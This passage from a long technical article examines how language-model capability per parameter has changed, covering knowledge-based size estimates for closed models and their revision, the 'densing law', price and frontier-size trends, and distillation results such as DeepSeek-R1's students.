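Small changes in the score have large effects. Each additional percentage point raises the estimated size by about 16%, and five points double it.

The first version of the paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion parameters. The two independent researchers traced much of that figure to a scoring rule. Models lost a point for each wrong answer, so small models that guessed freely could score below zero on the hard tiers. According to the paper, these negative scores counted in full, but the software replaced them with zero.

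This replacement, called flooring, raised the scores of small models and made the line flatter, so a given lead in score implied a larger difference in size. In Li's revised paper, with one point off for every wrong answer, the score rises by 16.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size if the software floors negative scores, and by 29.5 if it doesn't. A model that scores 16.5 points above the level for a trillion parameters would be estimated at 10 trillion parameters with flooring and 3.6 trillion without it.

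The replication also flagged 131 questions, or about 9%, as ambiguous or wrong. Some were about a researcher who shared a name with others, and some about a place name shared by several places. Removing these questions and the flooring lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The corrected line also fitted the open models less well, with R² falling from 0.917 to 0.815. The two researchers took the change as evidence that the method was too sensitive to such choices, and didn't present 1.5 trillion as the true size.

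Li accepted the criticism and revised the paper. In a public reply, he explained that he had produced the original in about four days with AI agents and without outside review. His estimates of GPT-5.5's size ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring rule and the set of models used. He concluded that he could not honestly give a single number and that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

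The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, so no score can be negative and flooring makes no difference. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The estimate still varies with the questions and scoring rules. With the original questions and no penalty, Li got 7.6 trillion. With the revised questions, different penalties and flooring rules give estimates from 1 to 4.9 trillion.

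The interval probably understates the uncertainty. The largest open model in the fit has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Li notes that only two reference points cover the range above about a trillion. Any estimate of several trillion therefore depends on the line continuing well past the data. It also depends on OpenAI's models learning about as many obscure facts per parameter as open models do. Better data or longer training could let a smaller model recall as many facts as a larger one. The method estimates the size of an open model that would recall as much, which isn't necessarily the closed model's size.

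### Refusals and written reasoning

A model that refuses to answer a question gets the same score as one that hasn't stored the fact. The questions about computer scientists encourage refusals, because they include an instruction to say so if the name is unfamiliar. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, and the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%. On the fifth tier, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. Taken at face value, the formula gives about 1.1 trillion parameters for the older model and 50 billion for the newer.

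Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from these scores how many of the missing facts Sonnet 4 still stores. Li thinks it plausible that most of the gap comes from refusals, and so treats estimates for cautious models as lower limits. Penalising wrong answers favours such models, but scores with or without the penalty can't separate what a model knows from how willing it is to guess. The heaviest penalty Li tried, with flooring, raises the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 from 0.54 to 1.5 trillion parameters and lowers the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which rarely refuses, from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion.

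Many models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Li compared 30 models with and without this thinking mode. It raised the scores of 18 models, and the average change was a gain of 2.3 percentage points. The benefit was largest for questions of medium difficulty and disappeared for the most obscure ones. Reasoning may help a model recall a stored fact, for example by retrieving related facts first, but it can't supply a fact the model hasn't stored.

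Individual results ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, had the largest gain. The formula estimates 181 billion parameters from its scores without thinking and 2.2 trillion from its scores with thinking. The parameters are the same in both cases, so a twelvefold difference in estimated size can come entirely from how a model answers.

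### Keeping facts outside the model

A model doesn't need to store a fact that it can look up. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input. The model still needs enough skill to phrase the search and find the answer in the passages. Li cites earlier work in which retrieval succeeded on less popular facts that models couldn't reliably recall from their parameters.

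Retrieval moves facts from the parameters to a disk. They still take up at least F × b bits, but disk storage is cheap and people can correct a fact without retraining the model. However, every question requires extra computation. At 2 bits per parameter, a 9-bit fact takes up about five parameters. If an 8B model has to read a 1,000-token passage instead, it performs about 16 trillion additional operations each time someone asks.

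Looking facts up also depends on reading comprehension, and sparse mixture-of-experts models did worse at this than dense models with the same loss. A developer who relies on retrieval might therefore do better with a smaller dense model than with a large model that has many inactive experts.

Retrieval can distort estimates of a model's size based on its knowledge, because a small model with a search engine could answer as many questions as a much larger one. Li argues that the tested models weren't using retrieval, since none got more than about 28% of the seventh tier right. A working search should find many of those answers, because a large share of the questions come from a public database. The argument is reasonable for the tested models, but it would have to be checked again for any product that searches without telling its users.

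## How fast is capability per parameter rising?

Storing obscure facts takes about as many parameters in a 2026 model as in a 2023 one, but small models have become much better on other tests. According to Stanford HAI (2025), which publishes the annual AI Index report, the smallest model to score above 60% on the MMLU exam benchmark in 2022 was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. In 2024 it was Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion. That is a 142-fold reduction in about two years, so the size needed for this score halved roughly every 3.4 months.

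PaLM is a poor starting point, though. Google trained it on only about 1.4 tokens per parameter (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, 2024), so it was much larger than its score required. It also wasn't the smallest model above 60% in 2022, when Chinchilla scored 67.6% with 70 billion parameters. Phi-3-mini is 18 times smaller than Chinchilla, which means the parameter count needed to pass 60% halved about every six months. Qwen2.5 1.5B, from September 2024, scores 61% and gives a similar rate.

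### Turning a score into a size

A comparison between two models depends heavily on the choice of models. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that works for any model with a known size and benchmark score. This measure, capability density, is a model's effective parameter size divided by its actual parameter count. The effective parameter size is the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference family would need to get the same score.

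Nobody has trained reference models of every size, so Xiao and colleagues estimate the effective size in four steps:

1. Train six small reference models, with between 5 million and 828 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. The text comes from the training data of MiniCPM-3-4B, one of the team's own models.
2. Fit a formula like Chinchilla's to their losses, L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β). The loss here covers only the answers to benchmark questions, including worked reasoning written by GPT-4o.
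3. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into a benchmark score. Most of the reference models do no better than guessing, so this step uses larger, well-trained models from the MiniCPM family.
4. Run both formulas backwards for the model being assessed. Its score gives a loss, and the loss gives the size of a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens.

A toy case with invented constants shows the calculation. Let N be in billions, and suppose that reference models trained on a trillion tokens have a loss of

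L = 0.4/N^(1/3) + 0.1,

where 0.1 is the part due to limited data. Suppose the score on a four-option test is

S = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^(10(L − 0.3))).

A new model with 2 billion parameters scores 62.5%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The exponential therefore equals 1, which makes the loss 0.3. Subtracting the 0.1 for limited data leaves 0.2, so N^(1/3) is 2 and N is 8. The new model does as well as a reference model with 8 billion parameters, so its density is 8/2 = 4.

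### Doubling every three and a half months

Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 open models on MMLU, the reasoning test BBH, a set of mathematics problems and two programming tests. They used only base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Meta's Llama 1, released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1. Google's Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3.

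The team then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density achieved by each date:

ln ρ_max = At + B,

with t in days. The slope A was about 0.0073, so density doubled every ln 2/0.0073 = 95 days. (The paper's summary uses a slightly lower slope and gives 3.3 months.) On MMLU alone, the slope was 0.0048 before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which corresponds to a doubling every 144 days.

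A longer version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. It covers 51 open models and finds that density doubled every 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* from Tsinghua University. At that rate, density rises almost 11-fold a year.

The largest models do not have the highest capability density. Llama 3.1 405B was among the best open models of 2024, but several smaller models were denser. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the cost of training very large models, which keeps developers from fully optimising them.

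Shrinking a good large model usually didn't produce a dense small one either. Xiao and colleagues looked at five models made by pruning, which removes parts of a network, or distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. Only Gemma 2 9B was denser than the model it came from. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, a 4B model derived from Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma 2 2B were all less dense than their originals. They suspect that developers trained the small models too little. The comparison is with the larger originals, not with models of the same small size trained from scratch, so it doesn't show that pruning and distillation are useless.

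### How much of the trend comes from the method?

Density counts every improvement in score as an improvement in the use of parameters, even if the developer only trained the model for longer. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the rise to more and better training data. They note that Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. By the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token, the 8B version of Llama 3 took more computation to train than the 65B version of Llama 1 (7.2 × 10²³ operations, compared with about 5.5 × 10²³), though it has only about an eighth of the parameters.

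The corrected Chinchilla constants give a rough estimate of the effect of longer training alone on density. If a developer trains an 8B model on 15 trillion tokens with exactly the reference family's recipe, a reference model trained on only 1 trillion tokens would need about 23 billion parameters to match its loss. The 8B model therefore has a density of 2.9, although the method has not improved. For a 70B model with the same training, the density is 21. Xiao and colleagues' own constants would give other values, but the effect arises because every model is compared with a reference trained on 1 trillion tokens.

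It makes no difference to someone who only runs the model whether a higher score came from longer training or a better method, but it affects how long the trend can last. Meta increased the amount of training text tenfold in the 14 months between Llama 1 and Llama 3, and developers can't keep up that rate.

The fixed token budget also means that small gains can produce huge increases in density as training runs get longer and scores approach the maximum. In the toy case, raising the score from 85% to 90% raises the effective size from 277 billion parameters to 30 trillion. Above about 91%, the effective size doesn't exist, because the required loss is lower than the 0.1 that remains after a trillion tokens, however large the reference model is.

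Extrapolating from tiny reference models adds further uncertainty. The longest reference run used about 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the trillion assumed in the calculation, and the largest reference model is far smaller than most of the models it helps to assess. The exponent α matters most, because changes in the logarithm of the effective size are proportional to 1/α. If the fit gave 0.35 but the true exponent were 0.30, a reported doubling time of 3.5 months should be 3.0 months. Xiao and colleagues checked that their curve from loss to score, fitted to models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, also works for two models with tens of billions. This supports the third step, but not the formula that converts loss into size.

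Fitting the line only to record densities makes the trend look tidier than it is. A record can only rise, and as developers release more models, the chance grows that one of them sets a record partly by luck. R² values above 0.9 are therefore less impressive than they would be for a line through all the models. Using records is defensible because the law is about what the best developers can achieve at a given date, and an average would include many models that nobody tried to make efficient. But the resulting line is a poor guide to the density of a typical model.

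Benchmark questions can also leak into the training data, which raises scores without adding any ability that carries over to new questions. In the toy case, five extra points on the test would raise the 2B model's density from 4 to 6.2, as much as about two months of the trend. Memorising answers takes hardly any space. MMLU has about 14,000 four-option test questions, so its complete answer key is about 28,000 bits. Xiao and colleagues left out instruction-tuned models partly because of leakage, but acknowledge developers now mix similar data into earlier stages of training. They planned to use newly written tests.

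The team also has an interest in the result. It supplied the training text for the reference models, and its own MiniCPM-3-4B is one of the two densest models in the preprint. Xiao and colleagues point out that a different choice of benchmarks or reference models would change the growth rate, so it would be valuable for an independent group to check the result with a different reference family.

### Do other measures agree?

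#### Computation for a given loss

Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, using their losses on Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. They started from the Chinchilla formula but let both parameters and data become more effective over time. In year Y, a model with N parameters counts as having

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

parameters of the kind available in a base year Y₀, and a similar factor applies to data. Multiplying the two gains gives the saving in training computation. The computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

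Ho and colleagues could determine the combined gain, but not how much of it came from better use of parameters. Their central estimates imply that the effectiveness of a parameter doubled only about every 12 years, while the effectiveness of a training token doubled about every nine months. But the interval for the change in parameter effectiveness includes zero. The two estimates also move in opposite directions, so fast improvement in parameter effectiveness and slow improvement in data effectiveness would fit the same losses almost equally well.

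This is consistent with the density trend, because almost all of the study's data come from before the period Xiao and colleagues covered, and small differences in loss can accompany large differences in benchmark scores. The study shows that training efficiency can improve greatly without an improvement in capability per parameter.

#### Price for a given score

A smaller model costs less to run, so falling prices are indirect evidence of shrinking models. Xiao and colleagues report that the price of GPT-3.5-level output fell from $20 per million tokens in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024, a 267-fold reduction. That comparison uses one fairly low level of ability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) covers frontier models on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, and finds that the price of a given score falls 5- to 10-fold a year.

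These prices also reflect better chips and more competition. If commercial models of a given ability had shrunk 11-fold a year, cheaper hardware should have made their prices fall even faster than that. Commercial models may have shrunk more slowly than the densest open ones, or developers may have spent part of the saving on longer answers.

#### The size of the best models

The best language models grew from 2017 until the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, GPT-3 had 175 billion, and GPT-4 had an estimated 1.8 trillion. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) describes how this trend then reversed, and estimates that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion.

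Erdil estimated these figures from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million tokens, while the original GPT-4 cost $60. Even GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper successor, ran at no more than 55 tokens per second. To reach GPT-4o's speed comfortably on the chips of the time, a model would have to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size. He warned that the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

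Comparisons with open models are firmer because at least one of the parameter counts is known. By December 2024, Llama 3.3 70B had a better overall benchmark record than the original GPT-4. If GPT-4 did have 1.8 trillion parameters, that is a 26-fold reduction in total parameters in 21 months, or a halving every four and a half months. But GPT-4 was rumoured to be a mixture-of-experts model, so the reduction in active parameters would be smaller.

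Erdil did not expect frontier models to keep shrinking. The switch from Kaplan and colleagues' scaling rule to Chinchilla's could happen only once, and he thought demand, whose sudden surge had made cheap models attractive, was unlikely to keep growing as fast. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would be larger than GPT-4. Companies don't publish the sizes needed to check this forecast, but the largest open models now have well over a trillion total parameters. The best models can stay large even as the size needed for a given ability falls, because developers can use the same improvements to make large models more capable.

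#### Models that fit on a home computer

Epoch AI measured how far the best models on a single gaming graphics card trail the best models of any size. Its analysts assumed that users round the parameters to about 4 bits and leave room for a text of 8,000 tokens. On that basis, Nvidia's RTX 4090 can hold a model with up to 28 billion parameters and the newer RTX 5090 one with up to 40 billion. They fitted one trend line to the scores of the best models within these limits and another to the overall frontier, and calculated the average gap in time:

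| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, ratings based on users' preferences | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI cautions that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The results fit this suspicion, since the lag is longest on the one measure that depends on users' choices. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that most frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, which complicates regulating them.

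A lag in months can't be converted into capability per parameter, because the sizes of most frontier models are unknown and the newer card let home computers run larger models. The underlying scores show how unevenly small models have improved. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, from August 2025, scored 61% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, about the same as the 60% scored by the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is about a hundred times larger if Erdil's estimate is right. But on MMLU-Pro, a broader exam, Hunyuan scored 52% and Claude 77%. The small model's capability density would therefore be far higher if calculated from GPQA Diamond alone than from MMLU-Pro.

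#### The latest estimates

Li found a nearly flat slope for obscure facts, which is the clearest exception to the trend. The slope amounts to a gain of about 1.3-fold a year in effective parameters, if there is any gain at all. Li fitted it to all the dated models, not just the record-holders.

The consultancy AIMultiple has published an index of "intelligence density" that covers 99 models through October 2026. The index rises from 100 in 2023 to 1,468 in 2026, doubling about every nine months. It combines active parameters with training computation and price, and it switched to harder benchmarks in 2025, so it can't be used to confirm or refute a trend in capability per parameter.

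The table converts the main estimates to yearly rates.

| Source or comparison | What becomes cheaper | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, PaLM to Phi-3-mini | Parameters for 60% on MMLU | 2022–2024 | 12-fold |
| Tsinghua University, densest open models | Parameters for a given benchmark score | 2023–2025 | 11-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a given benchmark score | Recent years | 5- to 10-fold |
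| Chinchilla to Phi-3-mini | Parameters for 60% on MMLU | 2022–2024 | 4-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Training computation for a given loss | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Li | Parameters for a given recall of obscure facts | 2023–2026 | 1.3-fold, or none |

Small models have clearly become much better at standard benchmarks, but a doubling of capability per parameter every 3.5 months is near the top of the range. That rate describes the best open models, on tests their developers were trying to do well on.

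### A 65-billion-parameter model in 7 million parameters?

One way to test the law is to extrapolate it. Llama 1 was released in February 2023, 46 months before the end of 2026. At one doubling every 3.5 months, density would rise over that period by a factor of 2^(46/3.5), or about 9,000. A model with about 7 million parameters should then match the 65B version of Llama 1. With the preprint's doubling time of 3.3 months, the factor would be nearly 16,000, and the model would need only about 4 million parameters.

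The calculation extrapolates well beyond the evidence. The journal version's data end in April 2025, after about 170-fold growth, and the densest models in the preprint had 4 and 9 billion parameters. Xiao and colleagues' smallest reference model, with 5.2 million parameters, is nearly the right size, but most of their reference models scored no better than chance. Almost all of a 65B model's ability would have to come from later improvements that work at this scale.

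Some evidence suggests that improvements that don't depend on scale are rare. According to Ho and colleagues, the Chinchilla rule cuts computation about 1.75-fold for models at the scale of GPT-2 and 4-fold at the scale of PaLM. They note that some older architectures can be more efficient than transformers when models are small, and therefore warn that their results are not compelling evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that scale-dependent changes account for 2,700-fold of a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which leaves only about 2.6-fold from changes that don't depend on scale.

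The law could not hold for factual knowledge down to 7 million parameters. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a model of that size holds between 14 and 25 million bits, or about 3 megabytes at most. It could store between 1.6 and 2.8 million 9-bit facts if it stored nothing else. At the same rates, a 65B model could store at least 14 billion. Li's line predicts a score of 53% on obscure facts for a model with 65 billion parameters and only 10% for one with 135 million, the smallest in the study.

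Even ordinary language would barely fit. The meanings of words are largely arbitrary, so a model has to store them too. A table for 32,000 tokens with vectors of only 256 numbers has 8.2 million parameters, more than the whole model. (The smallest reference model's count of 5.2 million evidently excludes its vocabulary table, since its layers account for all 5.2 million.) A developer could choose a smaller vocabulary, but the model would then have to build words out of more pieces.

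Most useful abilities combine knowledge with method. For example, a programmer has to know thousands of library functions as well as how to break a problem into steps. Li divides a model's parameters into those for facts, those for procedures such as reasoning, and those for language, and argues that better training reduces the number needed only for the last two. Suppose that facts take up a tenth of a 65B model and can't be stored in less space. A model with the same abilities then needs at least 6.5 billion parameters, so the gain can't exceed tenfold. Real networks may not divide so neatly, and an old model may have stored its facts wastefully. But if the division is roughly right, density on a mixed benchmark should rise quickly at first and then slow down as facts make up more of the remaining parameters.

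Narrow procedural skills have the best chance of fitting into 7 million parameters. Long addition, sorting a list and checking that brackets match all have short methods that work on inputs of any length. The small looped models did a similar task, arithmetic modulo 23. A 7-million-parameter model might well equal or beat Llama 1 65B at such tasks, especially if it was trained only for them. However, it would perform only about 14 million operations per token, compared with 130 billion for the larger model. On a problem that needs all of the larger model's computation, it would have to process about 9,000 times as many tokens.

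## What can a small model learn from a large one?

Developers can often improve a small model by training it to imitate a large one, a method called distillation. The large model is called the teacher and the small one the student. When a student with a tenth of the parameters comes close to its teacher's score, the teacher's extra parameters were unnecessary only if the student matches the teacher on everything users need and developers could have made the student without the teacher.

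### What a teacher's probabilities add

In ordinary training, the only feedback on a prediction is the token that came next. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) proposed training the small model on the large model's probabilities for every possible answer.

Suppose a training text reads "The cat slept on the sofa" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The table gives probabilities for the last word from a teacher and two students.

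| Next token | Teacher | Teacher at temperature 2 | Student X | Student Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| bed | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| moon | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

Judged by the text alone, the students are equally good. Both give "sofa" a probability of 0.70, so both have a loss of −ln 0.70, or 0.36. The distillation loss compares all three probabilities:

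loss = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ,

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. This comes to 0.64 for student X, almost the lowest possible value, and 1.33 for student Y, which rates "moon" far above "bed".

Each training step changes the student's score for a token in proportion to the target probability minus the student's own. If the target is the text alone, the changes for student Y are +0.30 for "sofa", −0.02 for "bed" and −0.28 for "moon", so "bed" becomes less likely even though it is a sensible word. If the target is the teacher's probabilities, the changes are +0.02, +0.25 and −0.27. Ordinary training would eventually correct "bed" too, but only after enough similar sentences that end in that word, whereas the teacher's probabilities provide the same information in a single example.

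The temperature, T, controls how even the probabilities are. A model first gives every token a score z and then converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

The temperature T is normally 1. Raising it to 2 increases the teacher's probability for "moon" from 1% to 7%. A higher temperature helps when the teacher is almost certain of the answer, because its information about the other answers is in probabilities so small that they hardly affect the loss at T = 1. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, the teacher gives one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and may give another 2 the reverse.

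Developers can combine the two kinds of feedback:

L = (1 − λ) × (ordinary loss) + λ × T² × (distillation loss at temperature T),

where λ sets the balance. The factor T² compensates for the fact that a higher temperature makes the changes from the distillation loss smaller by about that factor. After training, the student goes back to a temperature of 1.

In Hinton and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images, and one with about half as many parameters made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the larger one's probabilities, it made 74. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network that made 146 errors had no protection against overfitting and the large one had several kinds.

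The researchers then removed every 3 from the distillation images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they adjusted the one parameter that sets how readily it answers "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

### Text, probabilities or graded attempts

The simplest way to distil a language model is to train the student on the teacher's answers as ordinary text. The student then gets one token at each position, which provides less information than the teacher's full set of probabilities. But this method needs only the text, so the teacher can have a different vocabulary or be available only through a paid service. Training on the probabilities requires access to them and, in the standard form, a shared vocabulary.

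Either way, the student trains on text that it didn't write. In use, it has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this mismatch as the reason for on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answer and the teacher scores it token by token. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), a token's score is

ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability),

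limited to the range from −1 to 1. If student Y writes "moon", the difference is ln(0.01/0.28), or −3.3, so the score is −1 and training makes "moon" less likely. If it writes "bed", the score is +1.

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes this as a form of reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error with a reward. Normally the reward depends on whether the final answer is right, but here the teacher gives a reward for every token. According to *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM-5 have adopted the method for large-scale training.

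### When distillation beats ordinary training

*Distillation Scaling Laws*, by Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple, measures how much a student gains from its teacher's probabilities. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They distilled six teachers into students of many sizes in one set of experiments, and kept the student the same while varying the teacher's size and training in another. The teacher's size affected the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher with long training and a large one with short training produced equally good students if the teachers' losses were equal.

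The resulting formula predicts the student's loss, L_S, to within about 1%:

L_S = L_T + g × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ,

g = L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T/(d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁).

L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's parameter count, and D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on. L₀ is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters are fitted constants, with different values from those in the Chinchilla formula. The second term of L_S is how much the student's loss exceeds the teacher's.

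A better teacher has a lower loss L_T, but its predictions are harder for the student to match, so the gap g is larger. Suppose three teachers have losses of 2.6, 2.3 and 2.1, and a student falls short of them by 0.05, 0.15 and 0.40 (invented figures). The student's loss is then 2.65, 2.45 or 2.50, so the best teacher does not produce the best student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The formula depends on the teacher's loss relative to what the student could achieve alone, so the capacity gap isn't only a matter of relative size. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that giving the student more training can therefore change which teacher suits it best.

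Distillation beat ordinary training only when the student's training tokens or computation were limited. With enough of either, ordinary training always caught up or did better, although larger students needed more before it did. On this evidence, distillation helps a model approach the best loss for its size with less training, but does not lower that best loss.

The advantage also depends on what the compute budget includes. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter teacher provides probabilities for 100 billion tokens to a 1-billion-parameter student. Training the student takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, and running the teacher takes another 1.4 × 10²¹. The same total could instead train the student on about 333 billion tokens without a teacher. Training the teacher at the Chinchilla ratio would add 5.9 × 10²¹ operations. Busbridge and colleagues found that a developer who has no teacher and wants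 only one student should always train the student directly. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or has other uses.

### DeepSeek-R1's students

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) directly tested how well student models learn difficult reasoning, for which web text is a poor guide. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It then used R1 to generate about 800,000 training examples and trained six existing open models on them, with no reinforcement learning. The table gives the six models' scores on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), science (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

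| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
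| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The 32B student gets 91% of R1's AIME score with a twenty-first of the total parameters. But it is a dense model with almost as many active parameters as R1, so it needs much less storage but only slightly less computation per token. The 1.5B student saves on both, but its AIME score is just over a third of R1's.

The students were also capable before distillation. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* that the 1.5B student's base model, which Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics, solved about 60% of the MATH-500 problems.

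### Discovering a skill and holding it

DeepSeek also tried training smaller models without a teacher. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a 32B Qwen model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. Earlier experiments with a 7B dense model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model brought no meaningful improvement, and these models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The distilled 7B model scored 55.5%, so a model of that size can learn a skill from a teacher that DeepSeek could not train into it without one.

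A skill has two minimum model sizes. The discovery size is the size of the smallest model that can find the skill by its own trial and error under a given training recipe. The holding size is the size of the smallest model that can carry out the skill once its parameters have the right values.

The discovery size can be larger because reinforcement learning relies on the model finding correct answers itself. For each problem, DeepSeek's method generated 16 attempts and made the better ones more likely. If all 16 were wrong, checking the answers gave no indication of what to change. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, the chance is 1.6%. A student that trains on a teacher's solution gets useful feedback on every token, however unlikely it was to find the solution alone.

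The discovery size and the holding size are both hard to measure. In another DeepSeek experiment, reinforcement learning raised a 7B model specialised in mathematics to 22.3% on AIME, while the standard version of that model scored 7.9%. The discovery size therefore depends on a model's earlier training. R1 had a head start too, since DeepSeek found many answers written by OpenAI's models in the web text it had used. The distilled models give only an upper limit on the holding size, because better training might get the same scores from fewer parameters.

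Kim and colleagues tested whether distillation adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. They gave models 256 attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solvable if any attempt succeeded. DeepSeek's 1.5B student could solve 70.0% of the AIME 2025 problems, compared with 56.7% for its base model, a difference of four problems out of 30.

Kim and colleagues then trained their own student on a 32B teacher's correct solutions, using only problems that the base model could already solve at least once in 256 attempts. The new student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the base model solved just as many problems when given enough attempts. The new student never solved 7 of the 18 problems that the base model had solved between one and four times. They conclude that distillation helps a student solve problems it couldn't solve before only when it brings new knowledge.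 But their student trained on at most 30,000 solutions, compared with DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, so the amount of training could explain part of the difference.

*Solving Without Stopping* found a similar limit for on-policy distillation in September 2026. The teacher was Qwen3 8B, and the students had 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters. The table gives the average share of correct attempts on AIME 2026, another mathematics competition and 200 school problems. The teacher scored 59.5% without a separate reasoning phase and 85.7% with one.

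| Student | Without reasoning phase | Share of teacher's score | With reasoning phase | Share of teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 42.7% → 54.9% | 92% | 53.2% → 65.1% | 76% |
| 1.7B | 29.4% → 44.0% | 74% | 35.8% → 39.2% | 46% |
| 0.6B | 4.8% → 32.8% | 55% | 23.8% → 29.4% | 34% |

Before distillation, each student attempted every problem 32 or 48 times. In all 27 combinations of student, benchmark and training route, the share of problems it solved at least once in those attempts was higher than its single-attempt accuracy after distillation. Most of the gain came from problems the student could already solve occasionally. The main exception was the 4B student with a reasoning phase, which solved 40% of the AIME 2026 problems at least once before distillation and 70% after. The smallest student improved a lot without a reasoning phase, partly because it learned to mark its final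 answer.

### Why the smallest students struggle with long reasoning

A teacher's reasoning can be too long or too complicated to help a very small student. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten student models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared short solutions with long ones that included many checks and changes of direction. They also compared solutions from a 72B teacher with solutions from a 3B teacher. The table gives the Qwen students' average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

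| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| 1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| 3B | 40.3% | 43.4% | 39.7% | 39.4% |
| 7B | 48.9% | 47.2% | 48.9% | 42.3% |
| 14B | 59.2% | 54.3% | 52.9% | 49.9% |
| 32B | 73.0% | 59.3% | 59.5% | 53.0% |

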